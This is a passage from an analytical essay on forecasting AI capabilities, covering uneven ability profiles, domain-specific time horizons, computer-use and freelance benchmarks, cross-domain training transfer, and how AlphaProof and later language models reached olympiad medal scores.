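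The 6 has no effect on the correlation but an enormous effect on what a model can do. Write *d* for this gap and *t* for the score that a task needs. The chance that the model can do the task is

Φ((*x* − *d* − *t*) / 0.5)

Suppose an office task requires a skill score above −1, which 84% of adults have. A model that scores +4 in mathematics has an expected office skill of −2, so its chance of passing is about 2%. A person with the same mathematics score has a 99.97% chance, even though the correlation between the two skills among people is only 0.5.

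The table gives the chance of passing for different gaps. The correlation is 0.89 in every row.

| Gap between mathematics and office skill | Model at +4 in mathematics | Model at +5 | Model at +6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 97.7% | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 7 | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 50.0% |

The medal still helps predict when models will be able to do this task, even though the model that won it probably can't do it yet. With a gap of 6, a model at +4 will probably fail, but a model at +5 has an even chance of passing and one at +6 will almost certainly pass. If the best models gained one standard deviation in mathematics each year, they would become able to do the task a year or two after the medal.

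But that forecast requires knowing the gap and how fast the weaker skill improves, and neither can be calculated from the correlation. Suppose instead that office skill is half of mathematical skill, minus 4, with a remainder of 0.25. The correlation is still 0.89, and a model at +4 in mathematics still has an expected office skill of −2. But models would have to reach +6 in mathematics for an even chance of passing, so the wait would be twice as long. Both forecasts also assume that future models will follow the same line as past ones, which they may not if a developer starts to train mainly on mathematics.

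### Ability profiles

Finding the gap requires tests that compare models with people one ability at a time, because an overall average can hide it. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) points out that two models can have the same average score when one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. The paper recommends plotting success against difficulty, and it measures a model's generality by how tightly its successes cluster on that plot. The plot is more useful than the measure, which would rate a system that could do only the easiest half of a set of evenly spaced tasks as exactly as general as one that could do only the hardest half.

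*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities separately, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
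|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would suggest severe amnesia in a person. The mathematics tested here ranges from arithmetic to calculus and is much easier than the olympiad. Part of the memory test checks whether a system keeps applying a rule or correction over time without being reminded, which is close to what following up on an email requires.

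The memory score also shows a limit of correlational studies. If every model scores zero on a test, the test's correlation with the others is undefined, so researchers have to leave it out. Every correlation in a matrix can therefore be strongly positive even though the matrix omits an ability that all the models lack.

The total of 57 is harder to interpret than the separate scores. It depends on the choice to weight the scores equally, and it lets full marks for reading offset a zero for memory, even though good reading can't make up for missing memory in a job that needs both. The profile is also more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better on several rows.

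A comparison from August 2026 extends the Epoch Capabilities Index to four axes and puts people and models on the same scales. The human test-takers range from average people to committees of experts. A single axis could not fit both groups, because it would imply that whoever did better on science questions would also do better on puzzles. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, skilled generalists score 22%, experts 81% and the best model about 95%.

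On the science axis, which includes FrontierMath's research-level problems, the best models scored above every human group, partly because these tests heavily reward recall across a whole field. On an axis for long tasks that require a model to act, they had roughly reached the level of a skilled generalist. On the puzzle axis, they were probably above the average person but below experts.

These positions are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, so the fit relied on assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as generalists at everything. In four of the ten runs of the analysis, the best models instead came out below the average person on puzzles. The science result is more secure because the raw scores already show it.

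### Time horizons in different domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that it completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields. Apart from a correction for lucky guesses, the chance of success is

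P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

where *h* is the horizon, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR set β to about 0.6, so that each doubling of a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8.

In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in mathematics contests, science questions and programming. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when using a computer through its screen. If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in mathematics and 2 minutes in computer use, the formula gives a 50% chance of success on a mathematical task that takes a person 100 minutes, and about a 3% chance on a computer-use task of the same length.

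Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as the others but were about two years behind. That lag is consistent with a fiftyfold gap, which is 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. This resembles the invented example with a constant gap. The gap between self-driving and a mathematics contest, however, was widening, because performance doubled only about every 20 months in self-driving, compared with about every 3 months on the contest.

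The ratios are rough. METR had no scores for individual OSWorld tasks, and OSWorld was one of only two benchmarks of computer use. OSWorld's creators had traced 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a fairly narrow fault may explain much of the gap, though it might not explain why models also did poorly on WebArena, where they could read a page's underlying structure. Estimates are imprecise even in software, where METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. But a fiftyfold difference between domains is too large for errors of this size to explain.

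METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading a two-hour horizon as the ability to do anything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

Within a domain, tasks that are harder for people are sometimes also harder for models, as with programming problems that take people longer. Length matters much less for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell only from 81.7% on clips under two minutes to 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Premise 3 is therefore a reasonable approximation for some kinds of work and a poor one for others, and it is least accurate when a forecaster compares tasks from different domains.

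### Computer use

In 2025, METR did not know whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Performance on OSWorld has since caught up. Its tasks are computer errands that typically take about two minutes, and people completed 72% of them. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the top agent at 90.2%. The verified tasks are not identical to the originals, so the comparison with people is approximate, but models are no longer obviously worse than people at errands of this length.

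OSWorld 2.0 has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Many require combining information from several applications. As Epoch AI explains, a model completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it gets a partial score for the checkpoints it does pass.

As of late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the rankings on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, completing 44% of the tasks with an average partial score of 78%, so it earned about 60% of the credit on the tasks it did not complete. A partly completed task might be of little use to an employer if the missing step was sending the document.

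The 44% completion rate is less certain than the ranking suggests. Snorkel AI also lists the same model at the same effort setting with a rate of 31%. Steel.dev, which also tracks the benchmark, gives a best completion rate of 32.0% but warns that its entries mix different releases, step limits and graders. A rate of 44% also does not by itself show that a model performs worse than people, who failed more than a quarter of the much shorter tasks in the original OSWorld.

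The kinds of failure are more informative. Snorkel AI reports that agents lose track of information that is out of view or changes during the task, so they repeat earlier work, miss updates or act on outdated plans. Any of these could stop a model from following up on an email.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests models on paid work. Its 240 projects come from 23 freelance fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good, so it directly measures the level of performance.

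When the test came out in October 2025, the best rate was 2.5%. In the ranking of 10 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 had 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 20.8%, according to the Dutch news article *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

These tasks require specialist skills. Most adults and most olympiad medallists could not design an engagement ring in 3D software, so a low automation rate doesn't show that a model lacks baseline competence. The index is more useful for checking whether tasks rank in the same order of difficulty for people and machines.

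The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals. The models did no worse on longer projects, and if anything did slightly better. They could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Time is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since a long project may just be tedious. Still, it predicts failure well in programming, and it did not predict failure at all across this wider range of work.

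The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, and the results show that scores can rank models well but still misstate how capable they are. It calibrated the AI judge on older models, whose combined automation rate was 3.3%. The judge then ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. Someone choosing between models could have used the AI judge, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to give GPT-5.5 a client's project.

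Anthropic claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But the same model fell short of the professional standard on 59% of the freelance projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested it and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that rank highest for general capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

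A high score on such tests would also leave open how well an AI system could do much office work. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and two similar benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. Much office work is neither, because it depends on earlier conversations and on noticing what needs doing.

### How quickly weak spots can close

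A measured gap can go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments in which the player has to discover the rules, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model available at the March launch scored 0.50%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.16%, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*.

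In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see and remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the lower score for the Standard harness, which the Foundation uses to compare models like for like. The higher score is for the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. Both results are from the same day, so the difference isn't progress over time. It suggests that much of the model's remaining weakness was in keeping track of earlier moves, and that better supporting software could largely make up for it.

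Even the lower figure is a rise of more than 60 percentage points in six months. Someone who concluded in March that models would remain very bad at learning unfamiliar rules for years would have been wrong by September.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly too. Welingelichte Kringen cites the Center for AI Safety's estimate that the best score doubles every three months, and adds that this can't continue for long because the score can't exceed 100%. Better models are probably only part of the cause. For its July results, the Center also gave models better tools, a second agent to criticise their work, and up to 24 hours per project. These changes matter less to someone who only wants to know what AI can do with the best available set-up.

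*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence against the view that AI's feats are isolated. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 tasks from real occupations. The paper found little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and concluded that AI mostly improves continuously and across many tasks at once. But it included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, which leaves out the visual and interactive work where the largest gaps have been. Abilities can also improve together while a large gap remains between them, as in the example where office skill rises in step with mathematics but stays 6 standard deviations below it.

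The remaining gaps may be harder to recognise than the earlier ones. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a model that wrote six working games for an undocumented miniature keyboard at the first attempt and planned a small business after reading the public agendas of 201 local governments. The essay argues that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the reason. If so, a quick check for silly mistakes would miss most of what is wrong.

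Closing one gap also does not mean that the others have closed. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, but two months later it matched the professionals on only about a fifth of the freelance projects.

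## Whether training on one skill improves others

GPT-6 Astra's uneven results would be surprising if whatever made it better at one kind of task also made it better at the rest. Premise 2 has a statistical half, that abilities go together in AI systems as they do in people, and a causal half, that training on one task improves performance on others. The correlations between benchmarks support only the statistical half. If the causal half is true, the training that earns a model an olympiad medal should also make it better at following up on an email.

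### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI, in its essay on "Claudiness", describes two possible worlds in which one dimension would capture much of the variance in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, a model has many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely unrelated work to improve each one. The scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of these abilities.

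We can't tell these worlds apart from scores alone. Suppose three developers spend 10, 20 and 40 units on mathematics, and the same amounts on office work. In the contingent world, each unit adds one point to the skill it is spent on and nothing to the other, so the three models score 10, 20 and 40 on both skills. In the deep world, each unit adds half a point to both skills, and the scores are the same. But if a fourth developer spent 80 units on mathematics and none on office work, its model would score 80 on mathematics and 0 on office work in the contingent world, and 40 on both in the deep one.

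Epoch AI suggests finding an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it correlate with the general component. In the contingent world they shouldn't, because no developer would have paid to train that skill. But outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly may also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of tests.

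Researchers can instead run the fourth developer's experiment on a small scale, by training a model on one skill and testing it on others. One way to express the result is to compare the gain in skill B from training on skill A with the gain from training on B itself:

transfer share = (gain in B from training on A) / (gain in B from training on B)

With equal amounts of training, the share is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the contingent world. It is only one sixth in the mutualism example, where 16 abilities help one another grow and correlate at about 0.5.

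### Imitation and reinforcement

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, only on mathematics, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, which here were correct solutions from a larger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The table shows some of the scores as percentages.

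| Test | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

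Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning improved mathematics by a similar amount, but supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. In the same paper's survey of more than 20 published models, those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred more of their mathematical gains to other tasks.

Huan and colleagues measure transfer as the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For the reinforcement-learning model, this came to about 80% on other reasoning tasks and 29% on tasks that need little reasoning. But a relative gain is very large when the starting score is low, and a single test with a low starting score accounts for nearly nine tenths of the gain behind each figure. For the first figure, that test is planning, and for the second, it is answering questions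 in a conversation. The model gained less than one point on instruction following, the closest of these tests to filling in a form correctly.

Reinforcement learning's main advantage here may be that it does little damage to other skills. Huan and colleagues asked both trained models for a resignation email and compared their word choices with the original model's. Reinforcement learning had shifted the ranking of only 14 tokens (words or fragments of words), while supervised fine-tuning had shifted 158. Many of the 158 were words like "wait" and "alternatively", which are more useful for solving a hard problem than for writing a resignation email. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved a more balanced set of skills, but that gains outside mathematics were limited.

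*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) disputes that supervised fine-tuning is inherently worse. Training Qwen3-14B-Base for one pass through 20,480 mathematics solutions reproduced the weak transfer. Over eight passes, scores on several tests outside mathematics fell at first but later recovered. By the end, programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, science from 44.1% to 63.3%, and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. The same training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's programming score only from 29.1% to 31.0%, so stronger models may transfer more.

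Ren and colleagues also trained the larger model on worked solutions to Countdown, an arithmetic game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%, while its instruction-following score fell slightly, to 61.3%. Since the game contains no science, the model probably learned general habits, such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end. Models that learned to reason at length from the mathematics solutions also became more likely to reason their way into producing harmful content.

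Earlier comparisons may also have given supervised fine-tuning too little data. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning typically used eight attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they matched the total number of attempts, with about 138,000 examples that included wrong answers, they found that the two methods generalised about equally well. They suggest that larger datasets help because they include more of the rarer ways to solve a problem. The choice of method may therefore matter less than the amount and variety of training data.

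### Transfer into and out of mathematics

A forecaster who infers wider ability from an AI's mathematics olympiad medal is assuming that skills transfer from mathematics to other domains. In several experiments, skills transferred much more readily in the opposite direction.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, used reinforcement learning to train copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, each on 5,000 problems in mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, and then tested every copy in all four areas. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained the same base model on either 5,000 mathematics problems or 5,000 open-ended chat requests. An automatic check scored the mathematics answers, and a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people prefer, scored the chat responses.

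The table shows transfer shares calculated from these two studies and from Ren and colleagues' comparison of training on mathematics with training on programming. Gains are in percentage points.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gain | Gain from training on the tested skill | Transfer share | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Logic | 9.0 | 76.6 | 12% | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Puzzles | 3.8 | 26.7 | 14% | Yang and colleagues |
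| Logic | Mathematics | 24.2 | 25.7 | 94% | Yang and colleagues |
| Puzzles | Mathematics | 18.2 | 25.7 | 71% | Yang and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Open-ended chat | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45% | Yin and colleagues |
| Open-ended chat | Mathematics | 7.6 | 8.2 | 93% | Yin and colleagues |
| Mathematics | Programming | 17.6 | 29.4 | 60% | Ren and colleagues |
| Programming | Mathematics | 45.6 | 51.3 | 89% | Ren and colleagues |

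Training on other skills improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics produced a smaller share of the possible gain in other skills, with very little in logic and puzzles and more in programming. In Yin and colleagues' study, mathematics training raised scores on one programming test by 24.4 points, even though the training problems included almost no programming.

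Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model saw a lot of mathematics in pre-training, so later practice of almost any kind could bring out ability it already had. Yin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because most of the gains in mathematics and programming appeared with only 1,000 prompts. If it is right, chat training could have produced 93% of the gain from mathematics training without teaching the model any mathematics. The share was also lower on harder problems, falling to 61% on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest.

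Some apparent transfer may come from learning to present answers properly. Yang and colleagues' model scored 10.7% on graduate-level science questions before training on mathematics and 19.6% afterwards. Random guessing on these four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model was probably often failing to give a usable answer, and it could have gained the 9 points without getting better at science.

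In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on competition mathematics rose from 13% to 65% after it practised finding counterexamples to mathematical claims. On school arithmetic, where it already presented its answers correctly, reinforcement learning raised its score only from 83% to 88%, and supervised fine-tuning alone did not raise it. Better presentation can't explain every result, though. Yin and colleagues classified their model's errors on competition problems and found that mathematics training had reduced faulty reasoning from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while badly formatted answers fell only from 1.8% to 0.6%.

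Training on one skill can also harm another. When Yang and colleagues further trained a science-trained model on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained on mathematics first and science second, the science score was 40.8%. Neither of Epoch AI's worlds includes such losses, but a developer who adds mathematics late in training may have to do extra work to preserve other skills.

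These models have 4 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on a tiny scale compared with those of leading developers. Training on one skill may improve others more in larger models, as Ren and colleagues' results suggest. The tests also omit the memory demands of ordinary tasks, such as following up on an email.

### Early language models and the 2025 contests

Early large language models provide some of the best evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI recounts that models trained to predict the next piece of largely unselected web text overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Their developers did not have to build separate systems for translation, summaries and answering questions.

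The web contains translated pages, articles with summaries, and questions with answers. Training on this text gives a language model practice at many tasks, so it could become good at many of them without having a single underlying ability. If this practice explains the model's breadth, training should help least with tasks that people seldom write down from start to finish, which probably include following up on an email.

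Later evidence comes from programming and mathematics contests. In 2024, OpenAI prepared a special model for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls it o1-ioi. In 2025, OpenAI reported successes at the IMO, the IOI and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), a university competition, and said it had not trained a model specifically for any of them. It did not report that one model won all three.

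| Contest | OpenAI's system | Preparation, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| IOI 2024 | o1-ioi | Heavy fine-tuning and a hand-built strategy for testing solutions |
| IMO 2025 | An unreleased experimental reasoning model | No model specific to the IMO |
| IOI 2025 | A group of general-purpose models, the best of which was the IMO model | No custom model, and a simple procedure for selecting solutions |
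| ICPC 2025 | GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model | No model trained specifically for the ICPC |

The 2025 IOI result is the clearest case of one model doing well in two fields, mathematics and programming. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), OpenAI used its IMO model without modification, and only five of the 330 human contestants beat OpenAI's score. A year earlier, the specially prepared o1-ioi had narrowly missed a bronze medal.

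At the ICPC, GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems. The experimental model chose which solutions to submit and solved the hardest problem, on its ninth submission. In the announcement that Willison quotes, OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad did not say whether the experimental model was the one used at the IMO. Google DeepMind also reached gold level at the ICPC, with an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The version it used at the IMO had received extra training and hints for that contest, so its IMO result is weaker evidence of transfer than OpenAI's.

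OpenAI's results suggest that a developer no longer needs a separate model for each contest. They don't show that training on mathematics improved programming skill, because a general-purpose model can be trained extensively on both. OpenAI was already working on competitive programming in 2024, and it did not describe in these announcements how much it had trained the 2025 models on each subject.

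Mathematics and programming may also be unusually easy to improve together. OpenAI's Noam Brown linked the IMO result to new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. A critic quoted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* replied that proofs and competitive programming are poor examples of such tasks, and wanted to see results in a domain that is hard to verify. Experts can take a long time to check a proof, but they have much clearer standards for judging it than for judging whether a reply to a client was tactful.

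The 2026 disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture extends the evidence from contests to research. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* attributes the proof to a general-purpose reasoning model and says the company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem. But "general-purpose" doesn't mean the model had little mathematical training, and the result is still a proof that mathematicians could check.

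### What developers pay for

Developers spend heavily on specialised data, including reinforcement-learning environments where a model practises the work of a particular industry and is scored on it. Epoch AI considers this spending possible evidence for the contingent world, and stronger evidence than the second component in its benchmark data. If training on mathematics were enough to make a model good at accounting, developers would have little reason to buy environments for accounting.

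However, a developer might buy that practice even if transfer were substantial. If mathematics training produced 60% of the possible gain in accounting, the remaining 40% could still be worth the cost. Accounting practice might also improve other skills, and Epoch AI acknowledges that reinforcement learning could transfer very well despite the spending. The spending therefore suggests that transfer is incomplete, but it doesn't show how much transfer occurs.

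The second component, though barely larger than noise, also fits the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on multi-step coding tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. But three of the five models at the opposite end were versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI did not build as a reasoning model, so the component doesn't simply separate developers who invested in mathematics from those who didn't.

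*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), which puts people and models on the same scales, found that four abilities predicted held-out scores much better than one. But because the test-takers include people, this is weaker evidence about whether the models' abilities are separate.

Some developers still train models for a particular contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a training programme that combined selected problems, synthetic data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its developers then adapted this into a specialised system for the 2026 IOI. A year earlier, OpenAI had entered general-purpose models without such preparation. The same medal would be much better evidence of broad ability in OpenAI's case, because less of the work behind it was specific to the contest.

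A forecaster can use the transfer share to judge roughly how much to infer from investment in a feat. Suppose that training directly on office tasks would raise a model's score on them by 30 points. A similar amount of mathematics training would raise that score by 18 points if the transfer share were 60%, as from mathematics to programming, but by less than 4 if it were 12%, as from mathematics to logic. No experiment here measures the share for office work, but if it is low, an olympiad medal is better evidence of what the developer trained the model to do than of what else the model can do.

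AI could still improve quickly at ordinary tasks in a contingent world, because many customers want help with them. Epoch AI expects broad progress to continue as long as developers can afford to work on many skills at once. But that progress would depend on continued spending, and would probably be slowest on tasks that few customers will pay for or that developers don't know how to turn into training exercises.

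## What the 2024 and 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results showed

An olympiad medal combines the results on six separate problems, so it doesn't show which ones were solved. In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind solved four of the six problems and reached silver level. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five and reached gold. The methods were very different, and the 2024 systems had solved a problem that was harder for people than any the 2025 models solved, so the move from silver to gold doesn't show steady progress in a single ability.

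### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

A user builds a proof in Lean one step at a time. At each step, Lean displays the facts established so far and the goals that remain. The user enters a tactic, a short command that carries out a logical step, and Lean either updates the display or rejects the command. Once no goals remain, a small trusted part of the program checks the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof treats this process as a game. A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the current display, suggests promising tactics and estimates how much work is left. A search program uses both outputs to decide which lines to explore. AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic, which rewards short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into several goals, AlphaProof has to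 prove all of them, so it scores the position by the longest branch.

AlphaProof's learning method comes from AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaProof needed an enormous supply of problems because each theorem is a new starting point, unlike a game of chess, which always starts from the same position. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate some 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. A version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof spent the main part of its training trying to prove or disprove these statements, and learned from its successes. Even mistranslated statements were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

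This main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs (Google's AI chips) for 20 days. Producing the formal statements took about 100,000 more TPU-days. The version DeepMind used at the 2024 olympiad had similar training, though not necessarily on exactly this scale.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the problem. Gemini generates hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and AlphaProof practises on these and the original. The closest equivalent for a contestant would be a course of study built around one exam question.

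### The four problems solved in 2024

DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Two independent judges, Fields medallist Timothy Gowers and former olympiad gold medallist Joseph Myers, had told DeepMind that they mainly cared whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate the problems into Lean itself.

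The experts' first attempts to translate problem 5 failed, and they still had no usable version after a day. But in a side experiment, DeepMind's automatic translator succeeded on problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved, so AlphaProof might not have needed human translators for them.

AlphaProof did rely on a general-purpose model to propose answers. Four of the five problems required an answer as well as a proof, and for each of these Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code, proposed 500 candidates. The correct answer was always among them. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes on each candidate, trying to disprove it. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

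| Problem | Subject | System | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |

The total of 28 points was one short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

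AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, which deduces facts about a diagram by fixed rules. The language model can suggest extra points when the engine gets stuck. Problem 4 was to prove that two angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point that formed a right angle with two existing ones, which created several pairs of similar triangles and made the rest of the proof possible. Before the contest, it could solve 83% of the olympiad's geometry problems from the previous 25 years. Epoch AI considers the system too specialised, and its domain too constrained, for this success to reveal much about AI in general.

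AlphaProof's solution to Problem 6 looked the most impressive, because only five contestants solved that problem. It concerns functions that satisfy a certain condition. A person would normally derive general properties of such a function, such as that it never gives the same output for two different inputs, and build on these until the result follows. AlphaProof instead applied the original condition repeatedly, in what amounts to a long case-by-case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looks like AlphaProof's. Epoch AI suspects that most mathematicians would consider this style of reasoning a dead end for most interesting problems.

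Gowers was more impressed. He said a non-obvious construction that the program had found was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art. His reaction is compatible with Epoch AI's, because a proof can contain a clever construction and still be mostly drudgery. But problem 6 shows, as chess did, that a machine can sometimes use a large amount of search in place of an ability that people need.

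Search helped much less with combinatorics, which deals with counting and arranging objects. Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems. With about 500 TPU-days per problem, it solved 72.6% of the algebra problems and 75.7% of the number theory problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. With just two minutes on one TPU, it had solved 44.8% of the algebra problems, more than twice its combinatorics score with 360,000 times as much computation.

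Epoch AI's explanation is that combinatorics problems often have unusual set-ups, require little background knowledge and demand more creativity. Problems 3 and 5 didn't seem solvable through long, routine work. Lean may also be less suited to combinatorics, as the trouble with translating problem 5 suggests. Whatever the cause, AlphaProof's performance in algebra didn't reliably indicate how well it would do in combinatorics, even though olympiad contestants study both.

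### The two gold-level results in 2025

DeepMind had also tried a natural-language system based on Gemini on the 2024 problems, and said the results showed great promise but gave no score. In 2025, this approach replaced AlphaProof. The Gemini model used a mode called Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and can combine them before answering.

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
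|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the proofs | Formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Up to three days for a problem | Within the 4.5-hour limit | Same rules as contestants, according to OpenAI |
| Graders | Gowers and Myers | Official IMO coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |
| Score | 28 | 35 | 35 |

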